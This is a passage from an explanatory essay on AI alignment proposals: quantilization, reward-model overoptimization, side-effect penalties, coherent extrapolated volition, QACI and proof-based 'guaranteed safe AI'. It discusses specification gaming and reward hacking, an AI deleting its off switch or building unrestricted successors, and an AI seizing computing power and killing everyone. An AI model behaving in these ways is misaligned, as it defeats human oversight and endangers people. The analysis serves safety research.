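Quantilization is much less attractive for tasks that people can't do, because the cap applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. Suppose a person would come up with the design for a certain cure one time in a billion. To pick that design half the time, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of two in a billion. The formula then gives an upper bound of 500 on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

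Repeated use also weakens the guarantee. A system that takes a one-in-10,000 risk every day has about a 3.6 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a year. The risk grows much faster if the harm builds up over several choices. Suppose a catastrophe takes ten unusual steps, each of which a person takes one time in a hundred. The chance that a person takes all ten is one in $10^{20}$. But if each step is in the top 1 per cent by score, a system that quantilizes every step separately could take all ten with certainty.

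Designers can prevent this by making the system rank whole ten-step plans, which restores the cap of 100. But the system then has much less freedom. If that freedom is spread evenly over the ten steps, it is equivalent to choosing from the top 63 per cent of actions at each step. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected scores.

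This approach also depends on the base distribution. Designers could build it from a model trained to predict what people do, but a very accurate model might predict a single action with near certainty, leaving no alternatives to choose from. The ordinary risk is also hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that it is below one in a million, someone would need to observe about three million ordinary actions without a catastrophe.

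### When imitation is safer

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when the written score misses benefits as well as harms. It models an action's true value as its written score plus a hidden value, and assumes the designers know only that the hidden value of ordinary behaviour averages at least $-k$. If hidden values are never positive, a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus $k/q$.

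If hidden benefits and harms can both be unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee. Suppose one ordinary action in a thousand has a hidden benefit of a million and another one in a thousand has a hidden harm of a million. Under plain imitation, these cancel out on average. A 0.01-quantilizer picks at random from the top 1 per cent of ordinary actions by score. If the harmful action is in that group and the beneficial one isn't, the quantilizer picks the harmful action one time in ten and never picks the beneficial one, so its expected hidden loss is 100,000.

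The post *when to use quantilization* considers unlimited benefits and harms realistic when an AI works on general tasks by itself, because its actions could have distant consequences. It leaves open whether any important, narrower task meets the conditions for quantilizing. Performing slightly better than a person would have to be enough for the task, and people would have to convey everything important through either the score or their example.

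Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple tasks, using recordings of people playing as the base distribution. In one, the written score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while its true score depended on staying up and moving forward. A system trained to maximise the written score leaned over and fell. The quantilizers beat such maximisers in all three tasks, but they did clearly better than plain imitation only in the hopping task, at $q=0.01$, and somewhat worse in the other two.

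One possible reason is a lack of data. The hopping task had 3,835 recordings but the pinball task had 380, so the top 1 per cent of pinball recordings contains only about four games. The experiment supports limiting optimisation but gives only weak evidence that a quantilizer is more useful than a good imitator.

### A little optimisation of a bad proxy

Theorems 1 and 2 of Marklund and colleagues say that a safe proxy for unrestrained optimisation needs a great deal of information. Their Theorem 3, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", concerns an agent that optimises gently. It chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies as follows:

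$$\hat P_\lambda=\arg\max_P\Big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r]-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)\Big).$$

Here $P_0$ gives equal probability to the policies that look best to an agent that knows nothing, $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, and the KL term penalises departures from $P_0$. The optimisation pressure is $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero the agent keeps $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ grows it shifts towards the policies with the highest proxy scores.

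According to the theorem, for any limit, however small, on how many bits of information a proxy contains about the true goal, there is a proxy within that limit and a positive $\lambda$ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value, which is roughly how things stand without the AI. The only condition is that some policies in $P_0$ are sometimes better than others.

Marklund and colleagues prove this by building the proxy from a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise is as likely to raise the score of a good policy as that of a bad one, so under very slight optimisation pressure its effects cancel out on average, leaving the copy of the true reward to make good policies a little more likely.

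This is encouraging, but the theorem shows only that such a proxy exists. It doesn't specify how much pressure is too much, and real proxies often have systematic errors. The power company's score, for example, was consistently biased towards looser safety thresholds.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how the same proxy can help and then harm. Three possible outputs have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and proxy scores of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The system initially produces the worst output 2 per cent of the time and each of the other two 49 per cent of the time. Applying Marklund and colleagues' rule gives these results.

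| Pressure $\lambda$ | Chance of the worst output | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.82 |
| 30 | 7% | 0.86 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 69% | 0.55 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0.40 |

Light optimization pressure mostly replaces the mediocre output with the good one, but heavier pressure replaces the good one with the worst. A quantilizer with $q=0.5$ would produce the worst output 4 per cent of the time and achieve an average quality of 0.88, while one with $q=0.02$ would always produce the worst output.

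### Reward models pushed too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimise a language model to score highly on it. Because human judgements are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

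They measured how far the optimised model had moved from the original by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between them. When the system generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If the peak came at about 150 answers, for example, all the benefit would be gone at roughly 25 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

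Larger proxies and more data allowed more optimisation before the gold score declined. A language model five times larger gained less from optimisation, but it peaked at almost the same distance and with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is mildly reassuring about more capable models, though both models were small by present standards and could only write text.

Later work has found the same decline in other settings, but not in all of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports it in methods that learn directly from people's choices without a separate reward model. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, an imperfect proxy need not cause a decline. For instance, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly. The paper cites Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which the true reward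 keeps rising, rises and then falls, falls immediately, or falls and then recovers.

The harm from a proxy's errors depends heavily on which answers it misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a proxy that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of the worst. The first can look acceptable while the model stays near its starting point, then fail badly as the model moves away. A proxy that ranks the best answers accurately can guide training well even if it is wrong about poor ones.

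How far a model can safely move also depends on how much people have told it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\;\log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence and $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Developers should therefore increase $K$ only about as fast as the logarithm of $M$. Doubling the gain means quadrupling $\log M$, so a thousand comparisons would have to become about a trillion.

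This formula fitted the peak scores very well in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which again used a large reward model in place of people. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, and both fitted far better than a straight line. With more data, a proxy can therefore be optimised further safely, but the returns diminish very quickly.

### Why staying close can fail

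Only some kinds of error make true quality fall as the proxy score rises. Gao and colleagues show that if true quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, a higher proxy score always means higher expected quality. If the two curves have equal spreads, expected quality rises half as fast as the proxy score. The decline they observed must come from other kinds of error, such as errors that depend on the answer's quality or have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve.

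Heavy tails also undermine the usual safeguard of keeping the optimised model close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence is an average over all outputs, so it can stay small while a few outputs become vastly more common. Suppose the original model produces an output whose score is a million points too high once in a trillion attempts. A new model that produces it once in a thousand attempts gains 1,000 points on average, yet its divergence is only about 0.02. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, that divergence would allow a gain of at most 0.2 points.

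The new model behaves as before in the other 999 cases, so its huge score brings almost no real improvement. If the rare output is silly, the optimisation is wasted, but if it is catastrophic, the risk has risen from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. A 0.01-quantilizer can diverge from the original by as much as 4.6, but it would keep that risk below one in ten billion because it limits every action separately, not just the average.

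Gao and colleagues found that penalizing divergence worked much like stopping training early and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

### Penalties for side effects

Designers could also leave the search unrestricted and penalize every change the system makes to the world beyond the task. The broom would then lose points for wet floors and floating furniture, even if Mickey had never thought of floods.

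A penalty for changing the world still requires someone to define what counts as a change. The broom can't move if every disturbance of the air counts, but a list of protected objects leaves out anything its writer didn't think to include. The penalty also applies to good effects, so a system that cured a disease would be penalized for everything the patients went on to do, and might try to stop them from doing it. The penalty could still have a modest use, for example in making high-impact actions rarer in a quantilizer's base distribution.

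### Successors and rivals

A limit protects people only while the system and anything it builds keep to it. Everitt and colleagues showed that a realistic maximiser protects its goal function. But a limit on how hard to search is not part of that function, so a satisficer has no reason to pass its limit on to a successor.

Soares describes a similar problem with an off switch. Suppose designers give the broom a bonus that makes its expected score the same whether or not someone presses the switch. The broom then has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also none to keep it working. It would accept an update that deleted the switch's code, or build helpers that ignored the switch.

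A quantilizer does better, because it can build a maximiser at most $1/q$ times as often as ordinary behaviour would. MIRI suggests that it will avoid doing so if handing decisions to a maximiser is bizarre under the base distribution. That depends on whose behaviour the distribution describes. An AI engineer may build an optimising program every week, whereas a gardener hardly ever does, and a self-improving AI needs a base distribution much more like the engineer's. If one in a hundred of the engineer's actions is to launch such a program, a 0.01-quantilizer could launch one with certainty.

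Competition between developers threatens the limit even if the system does not. In the bell-curve example, moving from $q=0.01$ to $q=0.001$ improves the average score by about a quarter and raises the greatest possible risk tenfold. A developer who would bear all the damage might refuse to make that change, but one who keeps the gains while everyone shares the damage has a reason to make it, especially if a rival already has.

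Developers do keep some limits voluntarily. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often keep a language model close to the original model during training, or stop the training early. Competition encourages these limits as long as too much optimisation makes the product visibly worse. It does much less to encourage a limit that only prevents rare disasters, because customers would probably not notice if the risk rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

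## Goals defined by what people would decide after reflection

Limiting optimisation reduces the harm a bad X can do, but also the good a better one could do. A few researchers have looked for an X that would be safe to maximise without limit. Their formulas describe a process of deliberation rather than listing what people value, and the goal is whatever that process would eventually produce. Bostrom calls this approach "indirect normativity".

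### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision, box A, from his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

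An AI that followed humanity's volition would work out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would also account for how people influence one another as they mature, and would act where the resulting wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that can make this extrapolation unreliable.

| Name | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The wish is unpredictable | Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow |
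| Muddle | The wish contradicts itself | Fred wants a banana only when he hasn't got one |
| Distance | The wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now | Fred's wiser self wants something that makes no sense to Fred |

The strength and clarity of a wish matter as well as the number of people who share it, so a strong, clear wish of 10 per cent of people might cancel a weak, muddled one of 60 per cent. Preventing something also requires less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. The AI should not push cheesecake on anyone, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

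The main attraction is that nobody has to write a complete list of values. If human psychology has 245 drives and the designers copy only ten into a machine, it will disregard the other 235. Extrapolation starts from human minds, which contain all of them. It also gives the programmers some room for error, because the first version only has to be good enough to work out what program people would want in its place. But the programmers would still have a great deal of influence. Yudkowsky intended them to have no larger vote than anyone else, yet he concedes that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones.

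The essay does not supply a written goal. Yudkowsky calls the extrapolation step "something complicated" and says that writing it as an ordinary program would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless".

### Hibbard's critique

Hibbard, whose own proposal relied on recognising happiness in faces and voices, argues in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that the extrapolation will probably not converge. Any prediction of humanity's future is a probability distribution over many futures, and there may be no single volition that fits them all.

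Yudkowsky had planned for this, since his AI would stop safely. Hibbard answers that stopping safely would not prevent somebody else from building a superintelligence by other means, especially if the people who care about safety follow Yudkowsky's advice to ignore the politics of AI design. This seems right, and it resembles the Institute's later point about the seventh team. Hibbard also expected the US government to take over any small group that came close to success. He cited George Davida, a computer scientist whose work on an encryption device the government tried to suppress after he filed for a patent in 1977.

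He also asked what would motivate the AI before it was clever enough to extrapolate anyone's volition. Brains and evolution both depend on reinforcement, so a learning machine would presumably need some reward to become superintelligent, and the theory doesn't specify one. The objection still applies, because developers now train AI systems on rewards from early on, and a system might have acquired other goals by the time it could understand a formula like Yudkowsky's.

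Hibbard's remaining points are weaker. He thought it inconsistent to mock his proposal with the image of a solar system full of tiny smiling faces while trusting the AI to recognise human screams. But smiles were a problem because the machine would maximise them, a danger Hibbard later conceded. He also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem is an obstacle to proving that the AI's goal would never change. The theorem shows that any sufficiently strong, consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved, but this does not rule out proving specific facts about a particular program.

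### Christiano's exact version

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, turned the idea into an exact definition. According to Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet the "not terrible" bar, meaning that pursuing it without restrictions would not obviously have terrible consequences. He did not think it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the central idea in one line, which amounts to

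$$U(w)=\text{how good I would judge the world } w \text{ to be after idealised reflection.}$$

The AI then picks the action with the highest expected $U$. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains that Christiano makes "idealised reflection" exact by specifying a mathematical model of one human brain and an imaginary environment in which that brain can think for centuries about what is good. The person in the model has powerful computers to help. The AI maximises whatever goal function this person finally writes down.

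The definition is exact in the sense that a computer running it would eventually return a number, but this would take so absurdly long that the AI would have to estimate the answer instead. The definition can be fairly short because its content comes from a human mind, which may be how such a formula could avoid the information bound that Marklund and colleagues derived.

It is unclear whether Christiano's goal is a counterexample to the claim that every goal people can write today would end in catastrophe. "Not obviously terrible" is a modest standard, and the person's centuries of thought could end badly. The goal also requires an accurate model of somebody's brain, which nobody has.

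### Kosoy's precursor and Leake's file

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on AI safety, proposed that the AI find the person for itself. Her scheme is called PreDCA, short for precursor detection, classification and assistance. The AI models the whole universe, looks for the agent that did most to bring the AI into existence, checks that this agent is the intended human user, works out that agent's goal function and maximises it.

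Tamsin Leake, who founded a small research organisation called Orthogonal, worried that the search might settle on a nearby fly, or on the process of evolution. Leake's *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, a conversation between characters from a Japanese animated series, describes an alternative in which the AI looks for a computer file. Files are easier to define than agents. The scheme's name, QACI, stands for "question-answer counterfactual interval". It works as follows:

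1. A computer generates a file of several gigabytes of random data, and a person opens it. The person has resolved that if the file ever contains a readable message, they will spend about a week on it and then save a reply. In reality the file is noise, so no reply is needed.
2. The AI starts only after that week is over. Its goal is a mathematical formula that begins by locating the file within a model of the universe.
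3. The formula replaces the random data with a message, such as a request for a good way of scoring the AI's actions.
4. It follows the altered universe forwards to the reply that the person would have written.
5. It reads the reply as mathematics. The reply may be a finished scoring function, or it may call for another week with a new message, so that the person can pass notes to themselves for as many rounds as they like.
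6. The AI picks the action that it expects the finished function to score highest.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, define each of these steps. To replace the file, the formula uses a pair of programs. Program $f$ splits the state of the universe, $\omega$, into the file $q$ and everything else, $\tau$. Program $g$ puts the universe back together with a different file, $q'$:

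$$f(\omega)=(q,\tau),\qquad g(q',\tau)=\omega'.$$

For example, a universe's entire state might be the eight bits 10110010, where the first four are the file. Program $f$ separates 1011 from 0010. If the new message is 0110, program $g$ produces 01100010, and the laws of that universe determine what happens next.

Many pairs of programs could do this, so the formula gives each pair a weight. Simple and fast programs get more weight than complicated and slow ones. So do pairs for which $\omega$ and $\omega'$ share most of their past, because otherwise $g$ could "replace" the file by jumping to an unrelated history with a different person at the keyboard. The final score of an action $a$ is, in the simplest version, an average over all the hypotheses $h$ about which universe this is and where the file sits in it:

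$$\text{Score}(a)=\sum_h w(h)\,u_h(a).$$

Here $w(h)$ is the weight of the hypothesis and $u_h$ is the scoring function that the person would have returned if it were true.

A machine could not calculate exactly what people would decide after reflection, but it might guess well. Leake gives the example of asking whether a certain boy is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. An exact answer would require the history of the universe up to that boy, but anyone who knows him can give a sensible answer.

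### What the AI would maximise

QACI avoids several earlier failures. The score does not depend on anything the AI perceives, so the AI has no reward channel to seize and no use for a delusion box. It also has no inspectors to win over, because the person whose opinion counts lived through the relevant week before the AI existed. The formula has one fixed answer, which the AI can only estimate.

However, the formula scores only the action that the AI finally outputs, not what the AI does to the world while working out its answer. Leake says that, if it could, the AI would take over the world and kill everyone to get more computing power. The plan therefore requires a sealed computer with a single output, and an AI that stops after one action, perhaps a command for an ordinary computer to run. Leake expects that action to build and launch a better AI that does take its effects on the world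 into account.

An AI that maximised QACI's formula without restraint would be as dangerous as one that maximised compression. The proposal is safe only if the box contains the AI, which is an engineering assumption, not a property of X.

### Finding the right file

The file has to be long so that it is unlikely to turn up by chance. A four-bit pattern appears in about one place in 16, while a one-gigabyte pattern appears in about one in 2 to the power of 8 billion. The formula must also give enough weight to events that happen late in a universe's history. Leake and Persson make the weight of each step fall roughly with the square of its number, so step one million gets about a trillionth of the weight of the first. If the weight halved at every step instead, the weight of step one million would be a decimal with about 300,000 zeros after the point, and our own time would hardly count.

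Some matches will still be accidents. An early version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, predicts that its method of extracting the file will return garbage from nearly all other worlds, and expresses the hope that the correct cases will outweigh the noise. That hope is reasonable if the accidental scoring functions are unrelated, since they would favour different actions and largely cancel out. They would not cancel out if they shared a bias, for example towards very short commands.

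Accidents matter more because Leake and Persson rescale the replies for each possible location of the question, so that a reply counts in full however hard it was to find. They do this so that the person can attempt complicated things without losing influence. But if the formula puts the question in the wrong place and finds only one reply there, produced by an unlikely accident, that reply also counts in full.

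### Forged files

Forgery is a more serious worry. The formula gives some weight to every universe that a computer could simulate, and some of these may contain hostile superintelligences. One of them could fill its universe with copies of the file and replies that suit its purposes, to make the AI mistake those replies for the person's. An unsafe AI built on Earth after the interval might try the same thing.

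Leake and Persson include several defences. The formula gives priority to the reply closest in time to the question, which should favour the person over any later AI. A genuine reply carries a signature of about 270 megabytes, which is meant to require a lot of computation. The formula must also locate two other large records, one made before the question and one after it. These records could include a copy of Wikipedia.

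Leake is not sure that these defences are enough, and would like someone who knows more physics to check them. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe. A forger could then produce every possible file by generating random bits. Each file would exist in only a tiny share of the forger's branches, but the same is true of the real file if the person's computer generated it from quantum randomness. Making the file longer therefore doesn't protect against this kind of forger. The copy of Wikipedia may help more, because people on Earth wrote it, whereas the forger would have to match it by luck too.

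Even a small share of forged replies could decide the outcome. Suppose the genuine replies have 90 per cent of the weight and give a good plan 0.6 and the forger's plan 0.5, while the forged replies give the good plan 0 and the forger's plan 1. The forger's plan wins with an average of 0.55, against 0.54 for the good plan. If the genuine replies had given the forger's plan 0.1, it would have averaged 0.19 and lost. Leake and Persson consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule called Rose, which is designed to make threats less effective. Leake also suggests giving extreme scores less weight.

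### A thousand weeks alone

If the formula finds the right file, the plan then depends on one person's thinking, done one week at a time. A thousand rounds would give that person about 19 years to think.

If each round has a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster, say because a truck hits the person or a bad idea spreads through the notes, a single chain of a thousand rounds has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving. Leake proposes that the person set up many parallel copies of each round, so that later rounds can ignore a copy that has gone wrong. With three copies of each round and a majority vote, the chain would survive about 74 per cent of the time. This works for accidents like the truck, which happen to each copy independently, but much less well for errors of judgement, because all three copies are the same person with the same blind spots.

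The person can also infer that they exist only as a hypothesis in an AI's calculation, because the real file was noise and theirs contains a message. Leake thinks some people understand the idea well enough to carry on calmly and co-operate. That may be true, but nobody has been in this position.

Somebody might launch a dangerous superintelligence during the imagined week, before the person replies, which Leake lists as an unsolved problem. The person might also try to predict what the AI will do with each possible reply. The AI's behaviour would then influence the reply after all, and the AI would have some reason to behave in a way that led the person to choose an easy goal.

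### Whose deliberation counts

QACI gives all the power to its user. In the comments on *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change*, the organisation accepts this in return for an easier target. QACI would fill the universe with diamonds if the user wanted that. Leake expects a reasonable user to ask instead for something like a world in which everyone can reflect and choose for themselves. Nothing in the mathematics ensures such a request, so the choice of user matters as much as the formula.

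Other proposals include more people. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes Yudkowsky's approach, which combines the views that the whole human species might settle on after reflection and replaces the AI's code with whatever has the most coherent support among them. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* describes another scheme, MetaEthical.AI, which would start from mathematical models of all adult human brains. It would derive a rational goal function from each brain and combine these functions using a social welfare function, a rule for turning many people's preferences into one ranking. Both schemes need someone to choose the rule for combining views, and different rules can give different results from the same people.

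It is also doubtful that each person has one set of views that reflection would uncover. *normative extrapolated volition* gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but would give it up after a long talk about revenge's long-term effects on civilisations. A different talk might have strengthened the wish. A question about *25 min talk on MetaEthical.AI with questions from Stuart* similarly suggests that people's moral views seem to depend heavily on their surroundings, including competition for status. Some of those people may want to keep their views fixed and avoid any further reflection.

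*On the limits of idealized values* presents the philosophical version of this objection. It examines the theory that you should value whatever an idealised version of you would value. The essay finds problems of circularity, because somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements, and indeterminacy, because several idealised versions of one person might disagree. It concludes that the theory probably can't supply a single authoritative standard.

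Muehlhauser and Helm rejected simpler moral theories as goals for a machine and recommended theories based on what people would decide after reflection as a promising approach. The lack of a unique right answer is a smaller problem for safety than for ethics, because a designer who only wants to avoid catastrophe doesn't need one. Nearly every version of a decent person's reflection would presumably rule out human extinction, even if the versions disagreed about much else. The worry is about the exceptions, and about reflection that goes on so long that the person at the end has little in common with the one who began.

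### Why write the goal as mathematics?

Orthogonal argues for formal goals on the grounds that they can stay the same as a system improves itself. A goal can instead point to a concept in an AI's model of the world, such as its idea of a person. Leake argues that such a goal is fragile because the AI's concepts will change as it learns. An AI that formed its idea of a person before there were any digital minds might later split that idea into several, and its goal would not determine which of them to use. A formula does not depend on the AI's concepts, so the AI can pass it unchanged to every successor.

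This is an advantage, but the formula makes assumptions of its own. QACI treats the universe as a computation that proceeds in steps. Leake responds to the objection that the universe may be continuous by arguing that a computer can approximate a continuous universe as closely as anyone likes, so people inside the approximation could not tell the difference. If the assumption is wrong in some other way, the formula might locate nothing or the wrong thing, and an AI that preserved its goal perfectly would preserve that error too.

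Formal goals also reverse the usual relation between capability and danger. With reward or compression, a system that behaves well while weak finds a terrible way to pursue its goal once it is strong. A system with QACI's goal would guess badly at what the person would have decided while it was weak, and would guess better as it became more capable. One reader of the dialogue saw this as a drawback, because the AI might have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked at all, so people could not start with a modest version and gradually make it more capable.

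All of this assumes that somebody can build an AI that tries to solve whatever mathematical problem it receives. Leake treats that as a separate task and discourages people from publishing work on it, because others could use the work to give such an AI a bad goal. Maier and colleagues argue that errors in training prevent developers from robustly implementing an intended goal, however well they specify it. Today's language models learn from examples and rewards, so they work very differently from systems that accept a formula as their goal.

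Leake disregards these models because of a selection effect. If anyone had published a method for building AI that improves itself and pursues a coherent goal, Leake argues, everyone would have died soon afterwards, so survivors see only the less dangerous kinds of AI and wrongly conclude that the dangerous kind is irrelevant. Readers objected that the danger comes from capability. One pointed to ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity, which achieved nothing because it was too weak. The Darwin Gödel Machine also counts against the strong form of the argument, since it is a working, if limited, method of self-improvement, and nothing terrible happened after it was published.

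Leake considered the plan the best chance available but did not expect it to succeed. *Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* estimates that it will save no more than half of all possible worlds, and perhaps less than a tenth. In *Orthogonal*, the text that launched the organisation in 2023, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". The organisation's donation page, also written by Leake, still carried the launch text in March 2026. Orthogonal planned from the start to keep sensitive results private, so the unchanged text is weak evidence about how far the work has got. Others are still looking for a definition, including in *Gold-Standard AGI* (2026), which aims to define a final goal that correctly states what people want and had reached its 225th version by June.

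### Testing a goal that nobody knows yet

With the compression goal, testers could notice the encryption devices by asking which plan would score highest. They can't test QACI in the same way, because its scoring function doesn't exist until the AI has estimated what the person would have written.

Researchers could test some parts of this approach. Volunteers could spend weeks answering messages and passing notes, which would show whether people make progress this way or keep returning to the same questions. Programmers could hide a short file in a small simulated universe, such as Conway's Game of Life, and check that the locating step finds it. These tests would catch ordinary mistakes, but they would reveal little about what a forger far cleverer than the testers could do, or how people would be doing by the thousandth week.

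People could also examine the single proposed action before running it. But if the action were a program for a more advanced AI, they would face the problem Yudkowsky raised about Karnofsky's tool, that humans may be unable to understand a superhuman plan. Leake does not rely on such checks. In reply to an argument that controlling AI requires "detection and correction", Leake wrote that plans such as QACI don't really involve either.

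A trustworthy predictor, if one existed, could show people the world that the AI's action would lead to, and they would certainly reject an empty planet. But people today are poor judges of conclusions that took centuries of reflection to reach. Yudkowsky says that Fred might not recognise his own future selves, and that later generations may find something now considered normal, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages, as horrifying as people today find slavery. If people rejected every future that shocked them, they would lose much of the benefit of the reflection. If they accepted shocking futures on trust, they could not tell a wise conclusion from one that a forger had planted or that the person reflecting had reached after losing their mind.

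## Safety specifications backed by proof

A less ambitious approach is for people to state formally what the AI must never bring about, which doesn't require defining what is good. Before the AI may carry out a plan, a computer checks a proof that the plan complies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls such designs "guaranteed safe AI". Its co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, who wrote some of the early warnings about written goals.

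Proponents want proofs because tests can miss many flaws. For example, testers evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### A proof about a hot-water tank

A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI itself. The table shows what they might look like for a controller that heats a tank of water and must never let it exceed 80 degrees.

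| Part | What it does | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| World model, $m$ | Gives the possible results of each action in each state of the world, with probabilities where they are known | With the heater on, the water warms by 1 to 3 degrees a minute. With it off, the water cools by 0 to 2 degrees |
| Safety specification, $\psi$ | Gives a number from 0 to 1 to each combination of policy and world model | 1 if the water can never exceed 80 degrees, otherwise 0 |
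| Verifier, $V$ | Computes that number or puts a bound on it | Proves that the number is 1 |

The AI may use a policy $\pi$ only if the verifier shows that $\psi(\pi,m)$ lies in a permitted range. For the tank, the only permitted value is 1. For a less predictable system, the specification might require a probability of at least 0.999999 that nothing forbidden happens.

Suppose the controller turns the heater on whenever the water is below 75 degrees and off otherwise. If the water is below 75 degrees, it can warm by at most 3 degrees in the next minute, so it will stay below 78. If it is between 75 and 80 degrees, the heater is off and the water can't get hotter. Water that starts a minute at 80 degrees or less therefore also ends it at 80 degrees or less, so a tank that starts within the limit stays within it forever.

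Now suppose the controller turns the heater on below 79 degrees. Someone who tested the controller on a cold day, when the heater warmed the water by only 1 degree a minute, would never see the water pass 80. But the proof would fail, because water at 78.5 degrees could reach 81.5.

The guarantee is only as reliable as the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps has a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ of being safe in reality. If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each minute, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.86 per cent over a day but only 59 per cent over a year.

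Unlike most of the goals discussed so far, a safety specification can be completely satisfied. Once the water is certain to stay below 80 degrees, the controller can't improve on that by doing something extreme. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out specifications with unbounded scores for this reason. But a controller that never turns the heater on satisfies the specification too, so designers still have to give the system a task.

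### From 80 degrees to "no catastrophe"

All three parts become harder, to different degrees, if the specification is "no catastrophe". The world model has to include every effect that could matter, and many of those effects depend on what people do, which nobody can predict precisely. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a range of possible human behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it, just as the tank's model gives a range for the heater.

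The range of human actions to consider is difficult to choose. If it includes everything people might do, somebody could start a nuclear war whatever the AI does, so no plan would meet the specification. The specification could instead limit how much the AI raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. But then the model has to predict how the AI's actions would affect the chance of war, which again requires detailed knowledge of people.

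Critics might object that the world is too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans, which is possible only if sufficiently accurate models exist. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that people could understand such a model well enough to trust it, as they would have to before relying on the proof.

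The specification needs a definition of harm, and the paper offers one as a starting point: an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better one. Suppose an AI discovers a cure and withholds it from a patient, who dies. The AI has caused harm if the default is that doctors share the cures they have, but not if the default is that the patient has no cure. Someone has to choose the default and give every outcome a value, which brings back much of the difficulty of writing X.

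A simpler substitute is open to Goodhart's law. For example, "At least eight billion people are alive" would permit a world in which all of them are unconscious. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a specification may have to be highly accurate if a strong planner will be optimizing against it. A safety specification still has to do less than X, because it only has to separate catastrophes from everything else, not rank the acceptable outcomes.

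Narrower specifications are even easier. The paper's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working after a set time or outside a set area. These would block some routes to catastrophe, but not all, without anyone having to define "catastrophe".

### Auditing the specification

Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) describes how he hopes this could work with a superintelligent planner. He would specify only the absence of a catastrophe and perhaps a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. That would give people time to work on the harder problem of extrapolating humanity's volition.

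Yudkowsky's objection to Karnofsky's tool was that people can't understand a superhuman plan. Dalrymple answers that they don't have to, because people check the specification and the concepts it uses, and the verifier checks that the plan complies. He expects the people's task to be manageable because requirements are generally far simpler than engineering blueprints. In chess, for example, the rules and the definition of checkmate fit on a few pages, but a program that plays well is much more complicated.

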